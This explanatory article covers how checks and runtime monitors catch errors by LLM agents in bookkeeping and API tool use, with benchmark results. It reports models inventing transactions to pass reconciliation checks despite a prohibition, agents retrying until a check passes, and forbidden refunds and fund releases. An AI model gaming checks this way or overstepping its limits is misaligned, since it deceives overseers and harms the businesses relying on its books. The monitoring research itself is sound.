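In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction appears as debits in some accounts and equal credits in others. For the example invoice, the company debits 900.00 to purchases and 180.00 to recoverable tax, and credits 1,080.00 to the supplier's account. A trial balance lists every account's balance to check whether total debits equal total credits.

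Suppose a bookkeeper working by hand copies the credit as 1,800.00. The trial balance is then out by 720.00, which is 9 × 80. Any swap of neighbouring digits produces a multiple of 9. If the digits are a and b, the error is

(10a + b) − (10b + a) = 9(a − b),

multiplied by 10, 100 or more if the digits stand further to the left. Here the 8 and the 0 are in the tens and hundreds columns, so the error is 9 × 8 × 10 = 720. Bookkeepers therefore look for swapped digits when a difference divides by 9. It is only a hint, because one whole number in nine divides by 9 anyway, and a misplaced decimal point has the same effect.

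This check works because the bookkeeper copies the amount more than once and can make a mistake in one copy. Accounting software copies the invoice agent's 1,800.00 to both sides, so the 720.00 difference never appears.

### Errors that a balanced ledger hides

Even with books kept by hand, some errors leave the trial balance intact. Accounting textbooks list six kinds, and each has a counterpart in the invoice agent:

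| Error | What the agent does | A record that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Skips the invoice | The supplier's monthly statement |
| Wrong account | Records the invoice under a supplier with a similar name | The purchase order |
| Wrong principle | Books a machine that will last ten years as a repair | The company's equipment register |
| Wrong original amount | Enters 1,800.00 on both sides | The purchase order |
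| Reversed entry | Treats the invoice as a refund and debits the supplier | The supplier's statement, which differs by 2,160.00 |
| Compensating errors | Reads one invoice 100.00 too high and another 100.00 too low | The purchase order for either invoice |

These errors are locally well-formed, meaning that the output passes every check limited to its own type, range and structure. The entries use real accounts and ordinary amounts, and their debits equal their credits. Omission is the extreme case, because it leaves no entry to check.

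Current models still often make the second kind of error. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 118 cryptocurrency transactions from seven organisations. The models received the details of each transaction and had to reproduce the journal entry the organisation posted, choosing from a median of 569 accounts. In the best of three attempts at each task, amounts agreed with the posted entry 97.8% of the time, but the most important account was right only 56.3% of the time. Across all 4,248 attempts, that account was wrong 1,997 times and an amount was wrong 198 times.

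The models received the transaction values as input, so the high score for amounts doesn't show how well they would read an invoice. The benchmark also treats the posted entry as correct even if the organisation chose a questionable account, and nobody audited the entries for it. Khattab and colleagues work for Entendre Finance, a vendor in this market.

Researchers tested their own scoring by replacing every amount in the correct entries with 999.99. The debits and credits were then equally wrong, so the entries still balanced. The altered entries passed six of the seven required checks, including those on format and structure, and failed only the one that compared them with the correct answer. Most still received a partial score of 85% or 90%.

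### Why the two sides need different sources

An invariant detects errors only to the extent that the two values it compares come from independent sources. Two sources are independent if an error in one doesn't make a matching error in the other more likely.

Suppose the agent misreads 2% of invoice totals, and 1% of purchase orders contain a wrong amount. When both are wrong, suppose they show the same wrong amount one time in ten. If the errors are independent, a comparison misses a wrong total in

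0.02 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00002

of cases, or one invoice in 50,000. If the agent fills in the order amount from its own reading of the invoice, the comparison misses every misread total, or one invoice in 50.

Many real cases fall in between. A second model could read the same invoice, but a smudge on the scan might mislead both. If 30% of the first model's errors have a cause like this and the second model repeats them, the comparison misses errors on 0.6% of invoices, however accurate the second model is on clean scans. The comparison also can't detect a supplier's misprint, since both models would copy it as printed.

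People can exploit the same weakness deliberately. The Journal of Accountancy reports that employees at Satyam Computer Services created about 100 fictitious sales invoices a month between 2003 and 2008. The company reported the invoices as both revenue and money owed by customers, so the two sides agreed. The employees who entered the invoices could also hide them from the managers who would have questioned whether the customers existed, which removed the independent source.

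Sometimes two records agree because one mistake affected both. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a task set at a law firm that pays certain costs for its clients in advance. The firm had booked $23,500 of outside lawyers' fees as ordinary expenses when they belonged in the account for client advances. Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, found a balance of zero in both that account and the separate ledger of advances, and concluded that the records agreed and needed no adjustment. But the fees were missing from both places, so the balances would have matched whether or not the fees belonged there. The model had found the lawyers' bills but never opened the document that set out how to treat them.

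### A balance sheet compared with its own entries

A harness can also compare two parts of one model's reply. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave six models opening balances and sets of business documents, such as invoices, contracts and bank statements. Each model had to write the journal entries and state the final balance sheet. Ordinary code then replayed the entries from the opening balances and calculated the resulting balance sheet.

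The results for 480 sets without planted contradictions were:

| Model | Stated balance sheet correct | Replayed balance sheet correct | Entries written, as a share of those expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | 91% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 53% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 94% |

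For DeepSeek Chat, the replayed balance sheet was right and the stated one wrong in at least 40.6% of cases. A harness could detect all of these cases without knowing the correct answer, because the two sheets disagree. Ignoring the stated sheet and using the replayed one would be more accurate for most of these models, but it would leave nothing to compare the entries with.

Comparing a model's stated balance sheet with its entries is probably least useful for GPT-5, which had the most accurate stated sheets. More than half of those sheets were still wrong, but Tumpati and colleagues describe the model as comparatively self-consistent, and the comparison can't detect a wrong sheet that follows from wrong entries. It can also miss omissions. Grok-4.3 wrote only 40% of the expected entries, so its balance sheet could match the entries it wrote and still leave out much of the business.

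Tumpati and colleagues also tried returning the differences to the model and allowing one revision. On a smaller set of 143 records, this raised the share of correct stated sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points for three models. But in 23 of these records the documents contradicted each other, and the correct reply was to report the contradiction and leave the balance sheet empty. After the feedback, Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of identifying these contradictions fell by 52 points and Qwen's by 17. Gemini's fell by 13, which could be chance. Telling a model that two totals differ seems to encourage it to remove the difference, even when the documents can't be reconciled.

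Neither balance sheet depends on whether an entry has evidence behind it. Of Gemini's entries with the right accounts and amount, 52% cited the wrong documents. Stronger instructions about citations changed this error rate by 1.4 points, while removing all the irrelevant documents reduced it by 26.4. A rule that every entry must cite a document would therefore achieve little unless code also compared the entry with that document.

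The test used clean, synthetic documents and ran each model only once, and several of the models are now old. Real paperwork would probably cause reading errors as well.

### When the model can adjust one side

Even an outside source doesn't help if the model can see the source's figure and change its own figure to match. In 2025, the research company Penrose published AccountingBench, in which models closed the monthly books of a real software company over a year. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of human accountants' after the first month, but later they were more than 15% off, or about half a million dollars.

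The models nevertheless kept passing the reconciliation checks, which test whether the company's books agree with other records, such as bank statements. They had invented transactions or brought in unrelated ones to make the numbers add up, according to a passage from Penrose quoted on Hacker News, in a thread copied by the site frontpage. The prompt explicitly prohibited this.

Suppose the invoice agent forgets to record a payment of 720.00, so the ledger shows 720.00 more cash than the bank does. Recording the payment would close the gap, but so would an invented bank fee of 720.00. The bank's balance stops being independent evidence once the agent uses it to work out what to write, because the agent has then in effect written both sides. Human bookkeepers also invent entries to close gaps. Accountants call these "plug" entries, and one commenter in the thread said they were very common.

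A harness can make this harder by comparing individual transactions as well as totals. The invented fee would match no line on the bank statement, and the real payment would have no matching entry in the books. The harness could also hide the expected total from the agent, or deny it any tool that creates a transaction without a source document. Letting the agent retry until the totals agree would give it more chances to find a false entry that fits.

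### Later results with newer models

Newer models do much better on well-defined accounting tasks. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) compared Claude Opus 5 with 12 junior accountants on four simplified tasks from APEX-Accounting. The model scored 100% on all 20 attempts, while the accountants averaged about 37%. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored below that average.

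The full version of APEX-Accounting is harder. Its 160 tasks require a model to find the relevant files and decide how to treat their contents. Claude Fable 5 came first among nine models and met 56.4% of the grading criteria. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right in all eight attempts. Mercor, which made both tests, chose tasks on which three earlier models had scored poorly, so these figures understate how well models do on ordinary work. Claude Opus 5 was not among the nine, so the two results differ in both model and task.

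Neither test required the models to pass a reconciliation check before continuing, so neither shows whether newer models would still invent transactions. The tests do show which errors remain. Benchek and colleagues classified 74 failures by the three best models. Most were failures of reasoning, and none involved tool use. In one case, Claude Fable 5 released $15,000 that a donor had restricted, because it mistook a program director's report for the donor's written permission.

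Benchek and colleagues also compared a basic harness with one that checked tool arguments before running each call, blocked repeated calls and let the model delegate work to other agents. Across eight models, the second harness raised the average score by only 1.2 points. Checking tool arguments could not have prevented the release of the donor's money, because the amount and accounts can be valid even if the donor has not agreed.

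## How can a wrong tool result that looks right be exposed?

A consistency rule needs two values to compare, but a tool often returns only one. Suppose a manager asks the invoice agent how many of supplier V47209's invoices are unpaid. The agent queries the accounting system through its application programming interface (API), which accepts requests from other programs. The agent filters by "state", but the API's filter is named "status". The API ignores the unknown filter and returns an HTTP success code with a count of all 120 of the supplier's invoices, instead of the 30 unpaid ones.

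The response itself gives no sign of the error. The count is a whole number in the right field, and a supplier could well have 120 unpaid invoices. To find the error, the harness has to send the API more queries and compare the answers.

### How real APIs handle bad requests

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs. Ten APIs ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count as a success. The worst case was ChEMBL, a chemistry database, which returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225. Three APIs dropped a filter when its value contained a typo, and six of the 14 tested for page limits returned fewer records than requested without an error. Eleven of the 15 had at least one of these faults. The researchers chose the mistakes,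 so this shows how APIs respond to bad requests but not how often agents send them.

Commercial services have similar faults. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched one service for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. When they wrote the range as "51,200", the service returned 28,417 results. When they wrote "51-200", it returned 160,884, the same number as with no size filter.

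Across 27 vendors, Li and colleagues found that bad requests produced an error in all 111 cases where the rule appeared in the schema in a form that code can check. When the rule appeared only in the written description, 44 of 61 bad requests failed silently. But a shared validator raised 110 of the 111 errors before the requests reached the vendors, so the result mainly shows the value of a schema to check against. The validator belongs to Monid, a company the researchers are affiliated with. When they added one parameter's permitted values to its schema, the models' silent failures fell from 88 of 88 calls to 0 of 89.

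### Questions whose answers must agree

Software testers have long had to check answers they couldn't verify directly. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest path through a network. It reports a distance of 34 from point c to point a, which is hard to verify in a large network. But if every link works in both directions, the distance from a to c must also be 34. If the path passes through b, the distances from c to b and from b to a must add up to 34. Running these extra cases reveals the fault in the example program.

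A metamorphic relation is a rule like these, which connects a program's outputs for related inputs. Chen and colleagues intended the method for testing and also for software in everyday use, as long as the extra cases don't change the production database.

*Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning* (Rigger and Su, 2020) applies the idea to databases by splitting a query into parts whose results must combine to give the original result. One part returns the rows where a condition is true, another the rows where it is false, and a third the rows where a missing value leaves it undecided. Rigger and Su found 77 logic bugs this way, which make a database return a wrong result. In one example from their slides, MySQL omitted a row that belonged in the result.

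An alternative is to run the same query on two different databases and compare the results, but the databases may interpret the query differently. *Testing Graph Database Engines via Query Partitioning* reports that such comparisons raised many false alarms, while query partitioning raised none.

### The count identity

Dip and colleagues built SilentGuard, a harness that applies a two-way version of query partitioning to the counts an agent requests. Let N(A and B) be the number of records that meet conditions A and B. Every record that meets A either meets B or doesn't, so

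N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A).

In the invoice example, A is "from supplier V47209" and B is "unpaid". Suppose the company has 2,000 invoices in total, 400 of them unpaid. The identity then exposes several kinds of fault:

| What the API does | N(A and B) | N(A and not B) | N(A) | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | 30 | 90 | 120 | Holds |
| Ignores B | 120 | 120 | 120 | Fails |
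| Treats "and" as "or" | 490 | 1,630 | 120 | Fails |
| Reports at most 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Fails |
| Adds 1 to every count | 31 | 91 | 121 | Fails |
| Ignores "not" | 30 | 30 | 120 | Fails, although 30 is right |

The harness has to repeat the test for each condition. If the API ignores the supplier filter, it returns 400 unpaid invoices, 1,600 paid ones and 2,000 in total. The paid and unpaid counts add up to the total, so the test passes. Splitting the unpaid invoices by supplier reveals the fault, because the API returns 400 for this supplier, 400 for all the others and 400 for everyone together, and the first two counts don't add up to the third.

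With k conditions, the full test takes 2k extra queries. It caught every wrong count caused by the six kinds of fault it was designed for. It caught them all even when the harness stopped at the first failure, which reduced the average to 2.3 extra queries per faulty result.

The check is exact only if the API handles "not" correctly, as the last row of the table shows, and every record either meets B or fails it. If four invoices have no recorded status, the API might return 30 unpaid and 86 paid, which don't add up to 120. Rigger and Su's third query would find the missing four, but SilentGuard doesn't send it.

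The totals must also stay the same while the harness sends its queries. Li and colleagues sent one query twice and got 3,216,043 records, then 3,216,042. The identity held on all 25 live queries that Dip and colleagues tried, but that is a small sample.

One of SilentGuard's two simpler checks, the value-swap check, repeats a query with another value, such as "paid" instead of "unpaid", and flags the filter if the count doesn't change. It caught 26 of the 28 misnamed filters that the public APIs ignored. It could raise a false alarm if two values have equal counts, and it can miss an ignored filter if the total changes between the two queries.

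The published-parameter check applies the schema rule against unknown parameters, using the API's own list. It would stop the "state" request before it ran, without any extra queries. But it accepts a valid name with a badly formatted value, and it doesn't detect a filter written inside a search string.

None of these checks can detect when the agent sends the wrong query. When Li and colleagues asked models for certified pre-owned cars, all 23 calls searched for "used" cars, and the API returned correct results for that search.

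### Evidence, permission and enforcement

Dip and colleagues then tested what agents do with this evidence. Seven open-weight models answered 36 questions about how many of 400 synthetic records met two or three conditions. The API returned only a count, and each injected fault repeated on every call. In some versions of the test, a separate judge model assessed each result, with or without the answers to the extra queries.

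| What the harness does | Wrong answers, with a fault | Correct answers, with a fault | Correct answers, no fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 16.4% | 84.9% |
| Passes on the judge's advice, without the extra queries | 71.7% | 16.3% | 80.7% |
| Blocks what the judge rejects, without the extra queries | 70.8% | 16.7% | 83.7% |
| Passes on the judge's advice, with the extra queries | 71.2% | 17.4% | 86.5% |
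| Blocks what the judge rejects, with the extra queries | 6.1% | 3.5% | 81.7% |
| Warns the agent that the count check failed | 70.1% | 14.1% | 86.3% |
| Warns the agent and lets it decline to answer | 18.2% | 5.0% | 83.5% |
| Withholds the count (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 2.4% | 84.9% |

Blocking did not help without evidence, because the judge had only a plausible number to examine. Evidence without blocking also changed little. The judge that saw the extra queries flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault, but the agent still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of the flagged runs. Agents took some notice of the warnings. Their stated confidence averaged 0.43 after a warning, compared with 1.00 in runs without a fault, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning.

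Many models seem to have assumed they had to give a number. When a prompt let them say they couldn't determine the count, wrong answers after a warning fell from 70.1% to 18.2%, with rates ranging from 0% to 59% across models. A prompt that gave the same permission without any evidence left 73.3% wrong.

In SilentGuard, the harness, not the model, decides what to do when a count fails the check. It repeats the call once. If the new result also fails, the harness removes the number from the response and tells the agent why. It then rejects any final answer based on a count that hasn't passed. After two rejections, the harness itself answers that it can't determine the count. With these steps, at most 4% of any open model's answers were wrong.

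Much of this reduction comes from the harness withholding unchecked counts. A variant that applied a similar rule but left the failed count visible gave wrong answers 8.8% of the time. In about half of those cases, the agent kept sending other queries until one passed the check, then reported that query's count.

Hiding the count made a larger difference for the three frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna. Their rate of wrong answers was 70.2% without a guard, 33.9% with the count visible and 0.5% with it hidden. A warning alone reduced Sol's rate from 89.4% to 11.3%, but Luna's rose slightly, from 59.0% to 63.2%. When the models had to run the check themselves, only 4.5% of answers were wrong, but they answered just 20.4% of the fault-free tasks correctly, down from 92.1%. These runs took place on Genentech's internal platform, and company policy prevents the researchers, who worked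 there, from releasing the logs.

### What withholding costs

SilentGuard rarely recovers the right number. With a fault present, open models using it ended 95.8% of runs without a count, and correct answers fell from 16.4% without the guard to 2.4% with it. Most of the lost correct answers probably came from the fault in which the API ignores "not". That fault usually corrupted only the queries that the check sent, so agents without a guard gave a wrong answer in only 6.2% of those runs.

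Dip and colleagues estimate that if a quarter of calls were faulty, SilentGuard would answer 67% of questions and get 3.3% of those answers wrong. An agent without a guard would answer 90% and get 24.6% of those answers wrong.

An agent can recover if the rejection shows it how to correct the request. On nine of the public APIs, agents received documentation with one wrong filter name. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 69.5%. The published-parameter check did just as well alone, since it rejected the wrong name and returned a list of valid ones. When the documentation instead gave the wrong date format for a valid filter, that check did not help. The full harness cut wrong answers from 97.1% to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were correct.

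SilentGuard also did worse on faults it wasn't designed for. After finalizing the method, the researchers wrote six new kinds of fault and tested the harness on 216 counts without a model. Wrong counts fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, but correct counts also fell, from 38.9% to 19.0%. All the remaining wrong counts came from faults that kept the identity true.

### Rules mined from clean runs

Exact checks aren't available for every tool. Of 84 operations that Dip and colleagues examined in 13 public APIs, 61 allowed an exact check beyond the published-parameter check. Requests for a single record by its identifier usually didn't allow one. When there is no exact check, a harness can look for patterns in past results. Daikon, a program that Michael Ernst and others described in 2007, records values from another program's runs and infers conditions that always seem to hold.

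*Outcome Monitors* applies this approach to tool results. Its software reads results from runs without faults and accepts a rule only if no example breaks it. For example, it needs at least three examples to accept that a field is always positive, and at least four examples with three different values to accept a linear relation between two fields. It produced 15,041 rules from 400 clean workflows in under two seconds, without calling a model.

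If the invoice tool returned four invoices taxed at 20%, the software could infer that the total is always 1.2 times the subtotal. That rule would catch the misread total of 1,800.00, but it would also reject any correct invoice with a different tax rate.

When a tool result breaks a rule, the monitor leaves the result visible and adds a warning that names the broken rule and lists other tools the agent could use. Four models each attempted 80 workflows from ToolMaze, a test of multi-step tool use, with silent faults injected. With the monitor, completed runs rose from 35 of 320 (10.9%) to 90 of 320 (28.1%).

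A follow-up experiment attached a general warning to every tool result. Two models completed 43 of 114 runs when the warning listed alternative tools, 30 when it didn't, and 29 with no warning. Nearly all of the gain came from listing the tools. A specific description of the problem did no better than a general caution, although the test was too small to detect a difference smaller than about 18 points.

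This may explain why warnings helped in ToolMaze but barely helped in SilentGuard's counting tasks. ToolMaze often offers another tool for the same step, while in the counting tasks the only source was the faulty API.

Mined rules are also poor at finding wrong counts. When Dip and colleagues used them in the counting tasks, the rules fired in 3.5% of runs with a fault and 6.2% of runs without one. The wrong count of 120, for example, is hard to catch because past results for other suppliers probably include similar values. Blocking every result that broke a mined rule still left 70.9% of answers wrong.

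The rules work better when a fault changes the type or range of a value. *Outcome Monitors* detected about 46% of faults modelled on production incidents. For one of its two models, it caught 25 of the 30 faults that a rule about structured values could express, but only 6 of the 27 hidden in plausible text. The warnings didn't raise the number of completed runs, perhaps because agents already finished about two thirds of them without help.

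Mined rules can have exceptions, so SilentGuard estimates the false-alarm rate of a rule that held on n clean examples as 1/(n + 2). It withholds a result that breaks the rule only if this estimate is at most 1%, which requires at least 98 examples. No rule in its ToolMaze runs had more than 52, so in those runs SilentGuard only warned the agent.

### Retrying and repairing

Blind retry sends every call twice and keeps the second result, without checking either. On ToolMaze faults that affected only the first call, it completed 60.4% of tasks, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. SilentGuard repeats a call only after a failed check, so it can't replace a bad result that fails no check.

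But retrying can't correct a fault that happens every time. Blind retry left 74.4% of answers wrong in the counting tasks and 89.5% on the public APIs. In ToolMaze, it also repeated bookings, payments or messages 2.36 times per run, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard. Retrying only calls that read data would avoid these duplicates.

Agents that change the query themselves can also fail. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, 94 runs ended with no matching records, usually because the agent had used a term the API didn't recognise. Agents tried another value in 11 of these runs, but none found any records that way. In one run, the agent removed the filter and received a count of 42,619,384.

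Dip and colleagues also tested automatic repair, in which the harness recalculates a failed count by other routes and releases a new count if the route that produced it passes its own check. On the faults it was designed for, automatic repair gave correct answers in 57.3% of runs and wrong ones in 3.0%. On the six new kinds of fault, it released 49 wrong counts marked as verified, 34 of them under a fault in which part of the database failed to respond. Under that fault, 16 of the 36 counts were correct without any guard, but only two were correct after automatic repair.

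## How is a whole sequence of actions checked while it runs?

Every call an agent makes can pass its own checks while the calls together do something wrong. Suppose a manager approves an invoice for 1,080.00, and the agent then changes the recorded total to 1,800.00 and pays that amount. Every line of the `can_pay` precondition is true. The status field still contains "approved", nobody has paid the invoice before, the payment matches the recorded total, the account is right, and the purchase order, which covers several deliveries, has 5,000.00 left. The precondition misses the mistake because no field records that the total changed between approval and payment.

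*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents four short runs in which every call also occurs in a correct run. In one, the agent issues a refund without first checking the policy. In another, it edits a customer's file after the money-laundering check. The runs are designed so that a guard that looks at each call alone misses all four. A precondition could catch some of them if the database stored the relevant history, such as the approved amount, but many databases don't.

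### Events, traces and verdicts

Runtime verification means checking a program's trace against a formal rule while the program runs. The trace consists of events, such as an approval with its invoice number and amount, and a monitor reads them one at a time. Many of the rules use linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed for programs in 1977. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic:

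| Operator | Meaning at a given step |
|---|---|
| always p | p is true now and at every later step |
| eventually p | p is true now or at some later step |
| previously p | p was true at some earlier step |
| p since q | q was true at some earlier step, and p has been true at every step after it |

Two rules cover the most obvious mistakes with payments. For any invoice i and amount m:

always (if pay(i, m), then no revision of i since approve(i, m))

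always (if pay(i, m), then not previously a payment of i)

Here, a revision means editing the invoice or approving a different amount. The first rule forbids paying before approval or paying any amount other than the one approved. The second forbids paying twice.

A monitor reports "violated" if no continuation of the run can satisfy the rule, "satisfied" if every continuation would, and "undecided" otherwise. The two payment rules stay undecided while the agent can still make payments, because the next payment could be a bad one. The harness therefore lets the agent continue unless the monitor reports a violation.

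### A monitor for the invoice agent

Both rules fit into a small state machine with memory. The monitor keeps one record per invoice number, which starts as "open" and stores an amount once someone approves the invoice:

| State | approve(i, a) | edit(i) | pay(i, m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Becomes approved, stores a | Stays open | Violation |
| Approved | Stays approved, stores a instead | Becomes open, deletes the amount | Becomes paid if m equals the stored amount, otherwise violation |
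| Paid | Stays paid | Stays paid | Violation |

The two runs below each contain one edit, one approval and one payment of invoice 731:

| Step | Good run | State afterwards | Bad run | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | edit(731) | Open | approve(731, 1,080.00) | Approved, 1,080.00 |
| 2 | approve(731, 1,080.00) | Approved, 1,080.00 | edit(731) | Open |
| 3 | pay(731, 1,080.00) | Paid | pay(731, 1,800.00) | Violation |

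To prevent the payment, the harness has to check the call with the monitor before running it. If the monitor rejects the call, the invoice's state must stay as it was so that the agent can request a new approval and try again.

The monitor's memory also limits what it can catch. If it starts empty with each run, it won't detect that yesterday's run already paid the invoice, and a lookup in the payments table would work better. Two agents with separate monitors could each pay the invoice once. If the agent misreads the total as 1,800.00 and the manager approves that amount, the run satisfies both rules.

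### Actions that never happen

The two payment rules are safety properties, which means that any violation happens at a definite step and later steps can't repair it. "Every approved invoice is eventually paid" is a liveness property. No unfinished trace, however long, can violate it, because the agent could still make the payment at the next step.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) therefore tests such rules only on finished runs. When the agent tries to finish, Xiao and Nuzzo's group lists the unmet obligations, asks the agent to fulfil them, and counts any that remain as failures.

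A deadline turns a missing action into a safety violation. If the agent must pay within 14 days of approval and hasn't, the rule is broken on day 15. AgentLTL has an operator for deadlines measured in steps, and its monitor can enforce one as soon as the last permitted step has passed. A deadline in days also needs a timer, because a monitor that runs only when an event arrives won't detect a missed deadline while the agent does nothing.

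An agent can comply by doing nothing unless some rules require it to act. For example, an agent that never pays anyone satisfies both payment rules. Elkoussy and Perez ran into this problem with a rule that every file or function name in an answer must come from a file the agent had read. They asked models where certain functions were defined and told them to refuse if they couldn't find the answer. The share of Gemma-4-31B's answers that passed the rule rose from 1.6% to 13.1%, but only 3.4% of its answers both passed and were correct. Most of the increase came from refusals, which pass because they contain no names to check.

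### Enforcing rules while the model writes

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that checks each tool call as the model generates it. Its rules can refer to earlier calls, their results and the current database. For example, one rule allows an agent to open an order only if it has already looked up the customer by email, the lookup succeeded, and that customer owns the order.

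Agent-C handles each proposed call in four steps:

1. The model writes the tool's name and arguments.
2. Agent-C reads the parts of the database that the rules mention.
3. It adds the call to the trace and asks a solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas, whether any continuation could satisfy all the rules.
4. If one could, the call runs. If not, the model has to write another call, and after a set number of failed attempts it receives an error message.

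With open models, Agent-C can return to the start of the call without reprocessing the prompt. Commercial providers don't give it enough control to do this, so it has to resend the whole prompt. In a test with the small model Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, returning to the start of the call used an average of 359 output tokens per model call, compared with 600 for resending the prompt.

Kamath and colleagues used tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. Every run with Agent-C followed the rules. "Completed" below means that the agent solved the task and broke no rule:

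| Model and tasks | Followed the rules without Agent-C | Completed without Agent-C | Completed with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

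Agent-C's design guarantees perfect compliance with the rules, since it lets no violating call through. But the rules may not cover everything in the airline's policy or the customer's request. More than half of the airline runs with Agent-C satisfied every rule and still failed the task.

The benefit was clearer when users tried to obtain something forbidden. In 17 such retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful action 29.4% of the time without Agent-C and never with it. In one task, the user demanded that a refund go to a PayPal account instead of the original credit card, and the model attempted the refund even though its prompt prohibited it.

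Enforcement with Agent-C increased Qwen3-32B's average time on an ordinary task by 44%, from 333 to 480 seconds, and its peak memory use by about 3%.

AgentSpec, an earlier framework, uses a simpler mechanism. Each rule names a triggering event, a condition to test in the current context and a response, such as rejecting the call. With AgentSpec, Qwen3-32B followed the rules in 84.1% of retail runs and 79.3% of airline runs, and the violations included forbidden flight cancellations. But it completed 38.7% of airline tasks, slightly more than with Agent-C. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules for this comparison, so people who know that framework better might have got better results.

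Blocking an agent's unsafe calls doesn't always leave it able to finish its task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews a study on tau-bench in which a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Agent-C's results suggest the opposite, and since the first finding comes from only one study, it is too early to say which is typical.

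### Compiling the rules in advance

ContrAgent, a system from Xiao and Nuzzo's group, translates each rule into a state machine much like the invoice monitor. It calculates counts and sums separately and gives the state machine only the result of each comparison, such as whether the agent has made more than two transfers. The time to process an event doesn't grow with the length of the trace, and in one test the median check took about 0.1 milliseconds per call. By contrast, Agent-C's solver has to process the trace and the rules together at every call.

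Each ContrAgent rule also separates an assumption about the agent's surroundings from a guarantee about the agent's behavior. For example, the assumption might be that the approval service returns valid data, and the guarantee might be that the agent pays only approved amounts. If something goes wrong, the report shows which of the two failed.

The researchers tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, which simulates customer service in seven domains, such as a bank and a library. In some tasks the written procedure permits the customer's request, and in others it forbids it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the results were:

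| Safeguard | Completed permitted requests | Blocked forbidden requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker version of the model, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden requests, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. The models are now old, and a stronger one might follow a written procedure without refusing so many permitted requests. ContrAgent grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three researchers also work.

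### When a violation is harmless

AgentLTL applies one set of rules to three purposes: scoring finished runs, blocking calls and training a model. Its compliance score is

C = 1 − (weight of the violated rules) / (weight of all the rules).

Rules about the order of calls weigh up to four times as much as rules about exact arguments, so one early arithmetic mistake doesn't ruin the score.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 kinds of procedure with loops and branches, which require up to 50 calls to simple arithmetic tools. They generated the rules for each task automatically from one reference run. In the "warning" setting, the harness blocks a call that breaks a rule and returns the reason, but allows the call if the model immediately repeats it unchanged. In the "stopping" setting, the harness ends the run after repeated violations of the same rule.

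| Model | Compliance, no enforcement | Compliance, warning | Correct, no enforcement | Correct, warning | Correct, stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 | 0.96 | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 | 0.87 | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
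| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 | 0.82 | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |

Warnings improved compliance for five of the seven models. They also raised the average share of correct answers by about 2 points, but only because two models improved greatly while the other five gave fewer correct answers. Stopping the run reduced correct answers for every model.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right 94.4% of the time without enforcement, even though it passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of calls. Elkoussy and Perez found that models often made calls in parallel that were sequential in the reference run. Some of these violations were probably harmless, and blocking them interrupted work that would have succeeded. For example, an invoice agent could look up the supplier before or after the purchase order, so a rule fixing that order would only produce false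 alarms, but the order of approval and payment does matter.

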